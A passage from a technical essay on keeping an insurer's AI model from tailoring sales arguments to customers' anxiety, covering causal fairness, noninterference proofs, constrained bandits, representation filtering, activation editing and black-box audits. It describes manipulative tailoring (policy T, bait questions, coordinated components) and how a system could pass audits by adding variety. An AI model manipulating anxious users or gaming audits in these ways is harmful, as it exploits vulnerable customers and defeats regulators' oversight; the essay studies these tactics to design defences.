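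$$\pi(m \mid h, a) = \pi(m \mid h, a').$$

This rule places no constraint on an assistant with no stored profile. The assistant's only information about a customer's temperament comes from the transcript, so two customers with identical transcripts get the same distribution of replies under any policy, including one of detecting frantic messages and frightening the people who wrote them.

The rule therefore has to separate what the customer asked from how she asked it, rather than treat her messages as a whole as part of the request. The arguments that the assistant volunteers may depend on the content of her questions but not on their tone. The content is a resolving variable, like the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case. Her temperament may affect it, and we accept that effect because she chose what to ask.

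That comparison also shows how the exception can fail. If the university had steered women towards the competitive departments, the choice of department would no longer excuse the gap. An assistant can also steer what customers ask. Suppose it ends its first reply to everyone with "Would you like to hear what happened to a family whose pipe burst?" If 80% of anxious customers and 20% of calm ones say yes, the shares who hear the story differ by 60 percentage points, although the assistant has treated everyone alike at every step. To prevent this, the rule could count anything a customer requests at the assistant's suggestion as volunteered by the assistant. The insurer would then have to tell the story to both groups equally often or drop the invitation.

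| What the assistant may respond to | Are all her own questions answered? | Can her tone change the arguments? | Can the assistant use bait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anxiety influences | No | No | No |
| The whole transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What she asks, but not how | Yes | No | Yes |
| What she asks unprompted, but not how | Yes | No | No |

The last version is the strictest one that still lets the system answer her questions, but it is difficult to apply. Almost any mention of pipes will prompt questions about them, so an auditor would have to decide when an ordinary explanation becomes bait. A reasonable compromise is to forbid explicit invitations unless they are balanced, as in an offer to explain either the risks or the reasons people regret buying.

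Honest answers can still add up to a one-sided conversation, because a customer who asks five questions about floods and fires will hear a lot about those risks. The assistant can partly offset this by ending every conversation about a given house with the same short summary of the case for and against, whatever the customer's mood.

### Who decides what is relevant

All these exceptions depend on someone's judgement about which differences are relevant. The researchers who designed the causal definitions acknowledge this. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which includes the work on resolving variables, calls the labelling of features "deliberate judgment calls". *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) says that ethical standards and the context determine which causal paths are impermissible.

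Path-specific fairness is compatible with opposing judgements about how race may influence a decision. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe an admissions committee that considers race directly, as affirmative action, but blocks its influence through culturally biased tests. Another committee could forbid the direct use of race and allow its influence through test scores. Each would satisfy the criterion for the paths it chose to block.

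The choice of essential feature also changes who benefits from a decision. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate a mathematics department that admits half of 100,000 applicants and wants as many graduates as possible. This goal counts as fair if the essential feature is whether an applicant would graduate. If the essential feature is instead the admissions test score, the goal counts as unfair, and their correction gives minority applicants a small bonus. With that bonus, the department admits 13,114 minority applicants instead of 11,057, and 25,573 students graduate instead of 25,670.

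Jørgensen and colleagues suggest choosing such features by asking whether it would be legitimate to use each one even if it turned out to be strongly correlated with the protected attribute. But they leave the final judgment to human intuition, and an insurer's intuitions may differ from its customers'.

Users could decide for themselves which differences count. In the recommender system designed by Li and colleagues, each user selects the attributes that her recommendations must not depend on. This works for someone who is tired of being shown products for her age group. It protects anxious customers less well, because they may not realise that anyone is using their anxiety. A user's selections can also reveal something about her, since someone who asks a system to ignore her health may have a health problem. For systems that give advice, a regulator should set a minimum list of forbidden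 attributes, and users should be able to add to it.

The insurer could then argue that insurance is worth more to people who worry, because it relieves their anxiety. On this view, a customer's anxiety is as relevant as the age of her pipes, and policy T is good advice. The argument has some merit, since people do buy insurance partly for peace of mind. But if the regulator accepts it and makes temperament a permitted feature, the rule no longer restricts policy T at all.

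To reject the argument, the regulator has to explain why the customer's worry is a poor reason to lead with burst pipes. The assistant's opening might create much of the worry that the insurance then relieves, or she might be better off learning that her pipes are sound. These explanations depend on what she would otherwise have believed and what is good for her, the same questions that made "do not manipulate" so hard to enforce.

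An invariance rule still makes the dispute more manageable, because the regulator has to settle it once for each feature, in public and before the system talks to anyone, instead of investigating the motive behind each reply. The regulator can also let customers settle part of the dispute. If a customer says she would pay to stop worrying, she has made peace of mind part of her request and the assistant may discuss it with her, but it may not do so just because she typed nervously. These decisions don't carry over well to other products, though. The list written for home insurance would be wrong for pensions, because a pension adviser has to ask about a person's tolerance for risk.

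## Building the rule into a system

Once someone decides which features may count, an engineer must build a system that responds to them and not to the forbidden attribute. The surest way is to have a small, separate program choose the arguments and give it no inputs that depend on the attribute. Other methods limit the choices of a learning algorithm, or train or edit a model so that it carries less information about the attribute. These work on systems too large for the simple approach, such as a news feed or a language model, but they guarantee less.

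### A selector without the attribute

For the insurer's assistant, the program that chooses the argument (the selector) could take the age of the house and a random number and return "risk" or "cost". Two customers with equally old houses then have the same chance of hearing about burst pipes first, because the selector's inputs include nothing about how they write. The random number must also be independent of the customer.

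In computer security, this property is called noninterference. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that it requires commands from users with high security clearance to have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. In the insurer's case, the customer's temperament corresponds to the high-clearance commands, and the choice of argument to what low-clearance users observe.

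Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, apply the idea to decisions about people. If a program $P$ receives a protected attribute $g$ and other information $u$, noninterference requires that

$$P(g, u) = P(g', u)$$

for all values of $g$, $g'$ and $u$. The program may read the attribute as long as the attribute makes no difference to the output in question.

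Teuber and Beckert's best example is the German government's program for calculating wage tax, about 1,500 lines of Java. It uses each employee's religion to calculate church tax, so a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax too. Nobody could test every case, since the program has 35 inputs and 21 of them can be any whole number. Teuber and Beckert ran an existing security tool on the versions for 2015 to 2023, and it showed automatically that religion made no difference to the wage tax. A selector for the insurer would be far shorter than that program, so a proof is quite feasible.

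### Why a monitor of single conversations can't enforce the rule

An engineer can enforce some rules without changing the assistant, by adding a monitor that blocks bad conversations. This works for a rule like "never write to the network after reading a file", because one run of the program is enough to show a violation. But Clarkson and Schneider show that noninterference applies to the whole set of runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what other runs the system can produce. They call such a rule a *hyperproperty*.

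Suppose the insurer's monitor has data on each customer's temperament and the age of her house. Under policy H, which is allowed, each of the four types of customer sometimes hears about risk first and sometimes about cost first. A monitor that never blocks a permitted conversation must therefore accept all eight combinations of customer type and opening. Policy T produces only those same eight combinations, so the monitor accepts everything T does as well. The monitor can distinguish the two policies only by counting across conversations, which means comparing runs.

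Clarkson and Schneider also show that a system can follow a specification that satisfies a rule and still break the rule. Their example is a specification that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without saying how to choose. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. But a programmer can follow it by writing a system that always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. For the same reason, the insurer's specification has to include the probabilities of each opening, because if it said only that the assistant "may open with risk or cost", a developer could use policy T to make the choice.

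### What a proof covers

A proof of noninterference compares only people whose other information $u$ is identical, so it misses proxies within $u$. Teuber and Beckert illustrate this with an invented car insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only their gender and engine power. In their causal model, engine power depends on both aggressiveness and gender. If the insurer uses engine power alone, 36% of drivers would get a different decision had their gender been different. If it also uses gender, it can subtract gender's effect on engine power, making the decision counterfactually fair. They can detect the problem only by analysing the causal model and the decision program together as one program. They worry, reasonably, that companies will put a "seal" on their software without publishing the assumptions behind the proof.

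*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* gives formal rules for checking counterfactual fairness one decision at a time. The checker supplies a diagram of causes and the classifier's probabilities. In the worked example, a married man with a PhD has a 60% chance of getting a loan. To find what his chance would be if he were divorced, the checker changes his marital status and removes the facts it affects, which here are his income and years of experience. Under the rules, the checker can then cross off a remaining fact only if the change couldn't have affected it. If every remaining fact can be crossed off, the shortened record is a valid counterfactual. The classifier also gives this record a 60% chance, so the decision passes.

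The system takes the classifier's probabilities as given and determines which records to compare. It needs named variables such as income and degree. A customer's message to a chat assistant is a single piece of text that her temperament affects, so the same procedure would remove the whole message and leave the assistant with nothing to answer.

Other provers analyze the inside of a neural network to check whether any two people who differ only in the protected attribute would get different outputs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) points out that this is harder than the usual robustness check, which tests whether small changes to one given input matter, because the offending pair could be anywhere among the possible inputs. Network size severely limits these provers. *FairQuant* (2024) says that one earlier prover was evaluated only on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons.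 Large language models have billions of parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says that auditors of large modern models typically have to rely on generated tests instead, which give no certificate.

Even small networks rarely pass a formal check for fairness. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, cite earlier work that ran a prover on 25 classifiers, found 19 of them unfair, and couldn't decide on the other six. Zhang and Sun propose starting from a network that a prover can certify as fair, even a nearly useless one, and then training it with updates that provably keep it fair.

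This cleverly avoids the search problem, but the certified property is still that the output stays the same when only the attribute changes. A network that never receives the attribute has that property automatically, so the certificate wouldn't detect an assistant that infers from a user's wording that they are anxious.

### Bounding the probabilities of a learning system

A feed keeps changing what it shows as it learns, so nobody can approve a fixed table of probabilities in advance. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, built an algorithm for the minimum and maximum probabilities that Celis and Vishnoi had proposed. Write $s$ for everything the system uses about a user and $\pi_t(m \mid s)$ for the probability of showing item $m$ at time $t$. For every group of content $G_i$, the algorithm has to satisfy

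$$\ell_i \le \sum_{m \in G_i} \pi_t(m \mid s) \le u_i$$

for every $s$ and every $t$. No two users can then differ by more than $u_i - \ell_i$ in their chance of seeing that group.

This holds even if the system has no data on who is anxious. Because the bounds apply to everyone, they limit the gap between any two groups of users, such as anxious and calm ones, including groups that no rule-maker thought to list. I think this is the method's best feature. The insurer could set separate bounds by house, say 85% to 90% for the risk argument in old houses and 0% to 5% in new ones, which would give conditional invariance to within five points.

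The algorithm, Constrained-ε-Greedy, is a "bandit" method, meaning that it learns from users' responses to the items it shows and never finds out how they would have responded to the others. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the average reward (clicks, for example) that each item has earned so far.
2. Find the distribution within the bounds that would earn the most if those averages were correct.
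3. Draw an item from that distribution with probability $1 - \varepsilon_t$. Otherwise draw from a fixed exploring distribution, which also respects the bounds and gives every item a chance.
4. Record the response and update the average.

The exploration probability $\varepsilon_t$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Both distributions satisfy the bounds, so any mixture of them does too. The rule therefore holds from the first user, even while the system's estimates are still poor.

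Celis and colleagues measure the cost of learning by "regret", the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy that respects the same bounds. After $T$ rounds for one type of user, it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log T}{\eta\,\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the difference in expected reward between the best and second-best corners of the set of permitted distributions, and $\eta$ measures how much room the exploring distribution has before it hits a limit. The result is good because the bound on the shortfall grows logarithmically, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it. But each type of user needs separate learning, so the shortfall is multiplied by the number of types. If a rule-maker demands exact equality by setting $\ell_i = u_i$, then $\eta$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

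Regret also leaves out the revenue lost to the bounds themselves. Celis and colleagues estimated this loss in simulations, some using records of 21 people reading 3,403 news articles in seven categories. Limiting the gap between users to $1 - x$ reduced revenue by roughly $20x$%, for $x$ below one half. A limit of 75 percentage points would therefore reduce revenue by about 5%.

An adviser needs a limit nearer five points, which is far outside the range where this loss seems small. Under the tightest bounds, the algorithm did little better than picking items at random within them, partly because the simulation pessimistically assumed that readers get nothing from categories they don't normally read.

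The bounds also have no effect inside a group. If all arguments about risk count as one group, the assistant can save the most upsetting story for anxious customers, so the most alarming arguments need groups of their own. (Meta uses a different method to limit skew in housing advertisements, adjusting bids while a campaign runs.)

### Training the attribute out of a model

Many recommenders represent each user as a vector, a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. Li and colleagues pass this vector through a filter, a small neural network that is supposed to remove sensitive traits. They train the filter against "discriminators", classifiers that predict each trait from the filtered vector. The filter and the recommender minimise

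$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{C_k},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in the recommendations and $\mathcal{L}_{C_k}$ is the error of the discriminator for trait $k$. The minus sign means that the filter does better when the discriminators do worse. After each update, the discriminators get ten training steps to improve, and the cycle repeats. The weight $\lambda$ sets the priority between the two aims. If it is huge, the filter can succeed by giving every user the same vector, which is perfectly fair and useless.

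The 2021 experiments used a million film ratings from 6,040 people and a small set of insurance purchases. After training, Li and colleagues trained new classifiers, called attackers, to recover the traits. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, so that 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for one of the four recommenders on the film data, with a separate filter for each combination of traits:

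| Trait | Attacker's AUC before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Age | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Occupation | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The recommendations got only slightly worse. Without a filter, a film the user had watched ranked in the top five out of 101 candidates 64.7% of the time. Filtering out gender reduced this to 63.1%, and filtering out all three traits reduced it to 61.2%.

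The attackers had the same structure and capacity as the discriminators the filter had learned to defeat, so a stronger classifier might recover more about the trait. The proof that filtering makes the vector independent of the trait assumes that the discriminators have enough capacity and are trained until they can't improve.

A guarantee about arguments would require a limit on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If two groups are equally large and the total variation distance between their vectors is $D$, that classifier is right with probability $(1 + D)/2$, and the rate of any outcome computed from the vectors alone can differ between the groups by at most $D$. To guarantee a gap of at most five points, an engineer would have to show that no classifier can be right more than 52.5% of the time. An attacker's failure can't show this because it measures only how well one classifier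 did.

For an adviser, this kind of filter also removes too much. Guessing "anxious" for old houses and "calm" for new ones is right for 70 of the insurer's 100 customers, so a filter that removes all information about temperament has to blur the age of the house too. Customers then lose at least the 20 helpful openings they lose under equal shares. The engineer can avoid this by training the discriminators to tell anxious customers from calm ones only *within* each type of house.

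A recommender built on a language model may have no separate user vector to filter, because it can read the user's history as text. Newer methods therefore train the model's replies directly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts and labels each pair by whether demographic information affects the correct response. Where it doesn't, the method adjusts the rewards in reinforcement learning (training that favours higher-scoring replies) so that both prompts have the same expected reward. The paper reports that this improved invariance and preserved response quality. The labels are a sensible precaution because blanket instructions to be unbiased easily make models deny real differences.

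A policy can earn equal rewards across users while showing them different arguments. Suppose policy T opens with risk for anxious customers and with cost for calm ones. If the scoring system gives good openings of either kind the same mark, T earns the same reward from both groups. An engineer who wants the arguments to be invariant would have to compare the arguments themselves. Using pairs that differ in demographics may also do little to prevent tailoring to a customer who reveals anxiety only through a frantic tone.

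### Editing the model's estimate of the user

Instead of retraining a language model, an engineer can change its internal state while it runs. That state is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network, and an engineer can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from it whether the user seems anxious. The simplest edit takes the difference between the average state for anxious users and the average state for calm ones, and scales this to a vector $v$ of length one. It then replaces each state $h$ with

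$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The two groups now have the same average state, so any probe that computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers gives the same average result for both. The engineer doesn't need a list of phrases that express worry, because the edit acts on the state the model has already computed from them.

The edit may leave some of the information in place, because two groups can have equal averages but different distributions. Suppose two of the numbers are always +1 or −1, and they match for every anxious customer and differ for every calm one, with both versions of each pattern equally common. Both numbers then average zero in both groups, so the edit finds nothing to remove. But their product is +1 for every anxious customer and −1 for every calm one. Neural networks can compute combinations like this, so a probe's failure to find the information is weak evidence that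 the model has lost it.

The edit can also remove useful information. Among the insurer's own customers, 60% of the anxious ones and 20% of the calm ones live in old houses. If the engineer calculates the averages from these customers, the difference between the averages also includes 40% of whatever distinguishes old houses from new ones in the model's state. The engineer can avoid this by using pairs of messages that state the same facts, one in a calm tone and the other in a frantic tone.

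The trait can also come back after an edit, because the customer's words are still in the conversation and later layers can infer her mood again unless the engineer edits those layers too. Each new message adds evidence. Stored memory is a bigger problem, because a note from last month saying "worries a lot about water damage" states the trait directly. An engineer who relies on editing should check which arguments the assistant gives in long conversations with memory switched on, as well as whether the probe can still detect the trait.

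### Components that pass separately and fail together

Large products have many components, often built by different teams. Even if each component satisfies its own rule, the product as a whole can break the rule for users. Dwork and Ilvento have studied this problem, known as composition.

Competition for screen space can make an argument's reach depend on temperament even when the team showing it ignores temperament. Suppose an insurer's app has a single banner. The home insurance team wants to show its argument about risk to 60% of all customers, whatever their temperament. Another team runs a stress helpline, which can legitimately select customers for anxiety, and picks 80% of anxious customers and 10% of calm ones. If the helpline always gets priority, the home insurance argument reaches 12% of anxious customers ($0.6 \times 0.2$) and 54% of calm ones ($0.6 \times 0.9$). Neither team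 has done anything wrong, and only someone who checks what finally appears on the screen will find the gap.

Components can also coordinate so that each passes an audit on its own while the combination of arguments still depends on the user. For example, an assistant might open with risk for half of its anxious customers and half of its calm ones, and with cost for the rest. A second component then closes with either an alarming story or a reassuring one. Anxious customers get the alarming story after risk and the reassuring one after cost, and calm customers get the reverse. An audit of either component alone would find identical shares in both groups, but half of the anxious customers get both the risk opening and the alarming story, and no calm customer does.

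A stricter test for each component prevents this. Given the permitted features and everything the customer has already been shown, the attribute must not affect what comes next. If every component passes, the probability of the whole sequence is a product of terms that don't depend on the attribute. This test doesn't help with the banner, because the helpline has a good reason to use the attribute.

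*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) notes that a system may be fair for each of two attributes separately but unfair for the pair. For instance, an assistant could mention risk first to 90% of anxious young customers, 90% of calm old customers, and 50% of everyone else. If the four groups are of equal size, anxious, calm, young and old customers each hear about risk first 70% of the time, so a checker has to examine the combinations to find the problem.

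### A design for the insurer's assistant

If the insurer separates the choice of arguments from the rest of the conversation, it can get most of the benefit of a proof without proving anything about a language model.

| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Answers to the same few questions from every customer | Year of the house, last pipe replacement, language, reading level |
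| Selector | Year of the house and last pipe replacement | An ordered list of arguments |
| Writer | That list, the language and the reading level | Text that staff have approved |
| Answerer | The customer's messages | Answers to her own questions |

A form that asks customers to choose a date from a menu avoids relying on a language model to guess the age of the house from the conversation. The model's errors could vary with the customer's temperament. Suppose it wrongly records an old house for 15% of anxious customers in new houses and 5% of calm ones. If the selector leads with risk whenever a house is recorded as old, anxious customers in new houses will see risk first ten percentage points more often than calm ones, even though the selector provably does not use temperament.

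The selector can be a table that a person can read in a minute. It always includes both arguments, with risk first for houses with old pipes and cost first for the rest. The selector doesn't need randomness, and leaving it out makes violations much easier to prove. If two customers give the same answers on the form and get different openings, that pair alone proves a violation. The insurer should store the form and the opening so that an auditor can replay every choice. It should also require approval for any change to the table, because otherwise a sales team could gradually tune it.

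The writer can use a language model to draft the versions before the conversation, when there is no customer whose mood could affect them.

The answerer still has to read the customer's messages, so it can respond to her mood. The insurer can run it separately so that it can't change the selector's list, and keep only the form between sessions, not notes about the customer. The insurer can also check each answer for arguments she didn't ask about. An ordinary monitor can do this because each answer can be checked on its own. Invariance training and editing are also worth trying here, although they give only a weak guarantee.

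A nervous customer who asks whether her pipes might burst could still get a longer and more vivid answer than a calm customer who asks the same thing. The design doesn't prevent this, so the insurer has to test for it.

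## Testing from outside whether the rule holds

An insurer can inspect its own selector, but a regulator testing someone else's assistant usually sees only what customers see. The regulator can pose as many different customers, record which arguments each one gets, and compare the results. Researchers call this black-box testing because it uses only the system's inputs and outputs. A few dozen conversations are enough to reveal a violation as large as policy T, but detecting a gap of a few percentage points takes thousands. An auditor who stops early may therefore pass a system that breaks the rule.

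### How Cen and Shah's audit works

Cen and Shah designed their test to enforce counterfactual regulations, which list pairs of real or invented users whom the platform must treat similarly. For each pair, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Give the algorithm each user's details and collect a feed of $m$ items for each.
2. Estimate from each feed the parameters $\theta$ of the distribution that produced it. The insurer's assistant has one parameter, the probability of leading with risk, and the estimate is the share of openings that did.
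3. Square the difference between the two estimates and weight it by the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a feed reveals its parameters.
4. Fail the platform if the result reaches a threshold.

In symbols, the platform fails if

$$(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta')^{\top} I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta - \tilde\theta') \;\ge\; \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\theta'$ are the two estimates, $I$ is the Fisher information, $r$ is the number of parameters and $\epsilon$ is the false-alarm rate that the auditor will accept. The term $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large a weighted squared difference can get by chance. The threshold falls as $m$ grows, because chance differences shrink in longer feeds.

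The auditor doesn't need any real user's data and can repeat the test whenever the platform changes its algorithm. But the result depends on how well the pairs of invented users are chosen. If two users differ only in their stated politics, a platform that infers politics from clicks will treat them alike and pass. Cen and Shah suggest changing proxies such as clicks along with the attribute, but they leave building such pairs to other researchers.

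### Policy T on ten conversations

Applying the test to the insurer means treating the opening arguments of ten conversations as a feed of ten items. With one parameter and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chi-squared value is 3.84, so the threshold is $\frac{2}{10} \times 3.84 = 0.768$.

Suppose the samples match policy T's probabilities exactly. Risk comes first in nine of the anxious user's ten conversations and in five of the calm user's, so the squared difference is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. For a choice between two arguments, the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. The formula uses the value for the baseline user, who is whichever user the auditor lists first. With the calm user as baseline, the Fisher information is $1/(0.5 \times 0.5) = 4$, so the statistic is 0.64 and policy T passes. With the anxious user as baseline, it is $1/(0.9 \times 0.1) = 11.1$, so the statistic is 1.78 and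 policy T fails on the same data.

The two results differ because a share near 0 or 1 varies less from sample to sample than a share near one half. If the assistant leads with risk 90% of the time, five risk openings out of ten would be very surprising. If it leads with risk 50% of the time, nine out of ten would be less surprising.

Cen and Shah point out this asymmetry and note that it can be useful for comparing many users with one baseline. An auditor who wants symmetry can run the test in both directions or take the Fisher information at the midpoint of the two estimates. Here the midpoint is 0.7 and the statistic is 0.762, so policy T narrowly passes.

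Real samples rarely match the true probabilities exactly. The last column of this table gives the chance that policy T fails when the ten conversations with each user are sampled at random.

| Source of the Fisher information | Statistic if samples match T exactly | Result | Chance that T fails with random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 0.64 | pass | 40% |
| Midpoint | 0.76 | pass | 47% |
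| Anxious user | 1.78 | fail | 75% |

The anxious baseline raises too many false alarms, even though it looks best. Suppose a compliant assistant opens with risk in 90% of conversations, whoever the user is. There is a 35% chance that all ten of the baseline user's conversations open with risk. The estimated Fisher information is then infinite, so a single different opening for the other user counts as a violation. Overall, this assistant fails about 23% of the time, when the rate should be 5%. With the midpoint version, it fails about 1% of the time. The midpoint version is therefore safer for samples this small, although it misses policy T more than half the time.

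### What a pass guarantees

The 5% rate is inaccurate because the guarantee behind it is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only as the feeds become very long. Theorem 1 in Cen and Shah's paper assumes that the items in a feed are independent draws from a distribution in a broad standard class, which includes the bell curve. Under that assumption, the chance that the test fails a platform that treats both users identically is at most $\epsilon$ in the limit. If the distribution has only one parameter, the test also catches at least as many violations in that limit as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, excluding tests that fail some violators less often than compliant platforms.

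The theorem is about feeds, but the rule is meant to protect people's decisions. If two people are otherwise identical, only a difference in their feeds can make them decide differently. So if the best test can't tell their feeds apart, nobody could do so by looking at their decisions either.

For the estimate in step 2, Cen and Shah use the estimator that is right on average and varies least from feed to feed. They interpret this estimate as the belief of their "most gullible user". In one of their examples, a feed exaggerates the chance of rain. A reader who always expects rain and a reader who puts little confidence in forecasts both take an umbrella whether or not the feed exaggerates. The gullible reader takes one only when the feed exaggerates.

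This reader is the most gullible of the people whose beliefs are right on average. The definition does not cover more easily swayed people, such as a customer who hears about one burst pipe and concludes that her own house will flood.

A pass also applies only to the number of items the auditor collected. With the calm user as the baseline and samples that match exactly, policy T passes at 10 items but fails at 13, where the threshold is down to 0.59. Someone who reads a ten-item feed every day sees 300 items in a month, so an auditor who tests a single feed may approve differences that become obvious over the month.

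### How many conversations a small gap takes

Suppose an assistant leads with risk for 60% of anxious customers and 55% of calm ones. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs about 1,530 conversations per group. The usual approximation for two rates $p$ and $q$ is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}.$$

| True rates | Gap | Conversations per group |
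|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% (policy T) | 40 points | 17 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 5 points | 1,530 |
| 60% and 59% | 1 point | 37,800 |

The required sample size varies inversely with the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. These figures are for one request and one attribute. An auditor who also wants separate results for old and new houses needs twice as many conversations. A program can hold 3,060 short conversations with a chat assistant fairly easily, but getting 1,530 believable accounts per group onto a social network is much harder.

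The meaning of a pass also depends on the sample size. If an auditor measures no gap after 1,530 conversations per group, she can be reasonably confident that the true gap is below about 3.5 points. After ten conversations per group, she can rule out only gaps above about 44 points, so she could not exclude policy T. A certificate of compliance should therefore state the largest gap that the data could not rule out.

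Very large samples create the opposite problem. Cen and Shah's test checks for any difference, so with enough data a platform fails over a gap of a tenth of a point, even if the rule allows a gap that small.

### Passing the test by adding variety

In Theorem 3, Cen and Shah prove that a platform can build a feed that passes their audit and still maximises its reward, such as clicks, if three conditions hold. The reward must not depend on certain parameters of the feed, the platform must be able to use those parameters to make the Fisher information as small as it needs, and its stock of content must be rich enough to build such a feed.

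Suppose each article has a position on a left–right scale and the positions in a feed follow a bell curve. The reward depends on the average position but not on the spread. One user's ten articles average half a point left of centre, and another's average half a point right. With two parameters, the mean and the variance, the threshold is 1.20. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the statistic is 4 and the platform fails. If the platform raises the standard deviation to 1 and keeps both averages the same, the statistic is 1 and the platform passes.

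The key assumption, that readers will click just as much on a more varied feed, is doubtful. In simulations by Celis and colleagues, tight limits on tailoring reduced revenue.

Cen and Shah present the incentive to add variety as a benefit. Under a rule about medical advice on Covid-19, right-leaning users would also get articles from left-leaning outlets, and vice versa, although variety is not written into the rule. They have a point, since the wider spread in the example cuts the total variation distance between the two feeds from 0.68 to 0.38, which means the users see more of the same items. But 0.38 is still a large difference, and the platform passes because ten items are no longer enough to show that the feeds differ.

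Added variety mostly benefits a feed's users, because each of them sees many items. A customer who asks the insurer one question hears only one opening argument, and it makes no difference to her that other customers hear a mixture. An assistant that leads with risk for 70% of anxious customers and 30% of calm ones has the same 40-point gap as policy T. Yet if ten conversations match those rates, it passes the test with either user as the baseline, because the statistic is 0.762 both times. This is a loophole when the test is applied to an adviser. A regulator can close it by limiting the gap itself, because that limit treats a 40-point gap the same wherever it falls on the scale.

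### A test that allows small gaps

Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, propose a test that limits how much users' feeds may differ. The auditor chooses two distances, $\varepsilon_1$ and a larger one, $\varepsilon_2$. The platform should pass if the distance between users' feeds is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and fail if it is at least $\varepsilon_2$. Between the two, the test may give either result.

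They also drop the assumption that items are independent. In their model, the next item depends on the current one. If $Q_i(\ell)$ is the distribution of what user $i$ sees right after item $\ell$, the quantity under test is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{U}} \max_{\ell} \lVert Q_i(\ell) - Q_j(\ell) \rVert_1,$$

which is the largest difference for each pair of users, averaged over all the pairs in the list $\mathcal{U}$. The double bars mean the sum of absolute differences, so the numbers are twice the total variation distance. A tolerance of five points is 0.10 on this scale.

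Checking what follows each item reveals tricks that don't show up in each item's overall share. For example, a system could show anxious and calm customers every item equally often, but follow the risk argument with an alarming story for anxious customers and a reassuring one for calm customers.

Huleihel and Refael also give bounds on the amount of data. In the simpler case of independent items, the number needed from each user is at most of the order of

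$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\delta U}} + \frac{n^{2/3}}{U\,\varepsilon_2^{4/3}} + n\rho(1+\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_2^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of kinds of item, $U$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. The term with $\rho$ is the price of tolerance. It vanishes if $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, and it doesn't shrink when the auditor adds more pairs. With no tolerance, doubling the kinds of item raises the bound by 40 to 60%, but when the tolerance term dominates, it doubles the bound. The result leaves out a constant factor, so an auditor can use it to see how the work grows but not to plan a particular audit.

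When items depend on each other, the auditor must wait until every kind of item has appeared often enough, so the rarest kind determines how many items she needs. If one item in a thousand is an upsetting story and she needs to see 50 of them, she must collect about 50,000 items. This is discouraging because the rare and alarming messages are the ones most worth checking.

Huleihel and Refael also differ from Cen and Shah in averaging over pairs. They argue that the "most gullible user" may be unrealistically gullible and produce too many false alarms, and that a test built around the worst case leaves ordinary users no room to change their opinions gradually. But averages can hide serious harm to a few people, which is why Cen and Shah test each pair separately. An auditor of an assistant that might exploit vulnerable people should do the same, and Huleihel and Refael say their methods can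 handle the worst case too.

### AI agents on a live platform

Both audits rely on the auditor being able to collect a feed for any user she invents. On a real social network, what someone sees depends on weeks of clicks and follows, so an invented user has to click and follow as a real person would. Earlier studies mostly used scripted accounts, which behave rather predictably.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each account used one of 14 personas, which combined demographic details with a political type. GPT-4o read the text of each post and chose, as that persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every day, the accounts spent four sessions on the algorithmic "For You"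 feed and four on the chronological "Following" feed.

Each persona had 80 accounts with identical instructions. Twenty kept the persona's own details. Each of the other three groups of twenty differed in one detail that X could see or guess: the birth date, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location of the internet connection. Because all 80 accounts chose actions the same way, a difference between the groups shows how X responds to the changed detail.

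The design works even if GPT-4o doesn't imitate a person perfectly. If it likes too many posts, it does so in all four groups, and a constant bias like this cancels out when the groups are compared.

The For You feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the Following feed. The table shows the relative change for all accounts and for each political side. "n.s." marks figures not distinguishable from zero.

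| Posts | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
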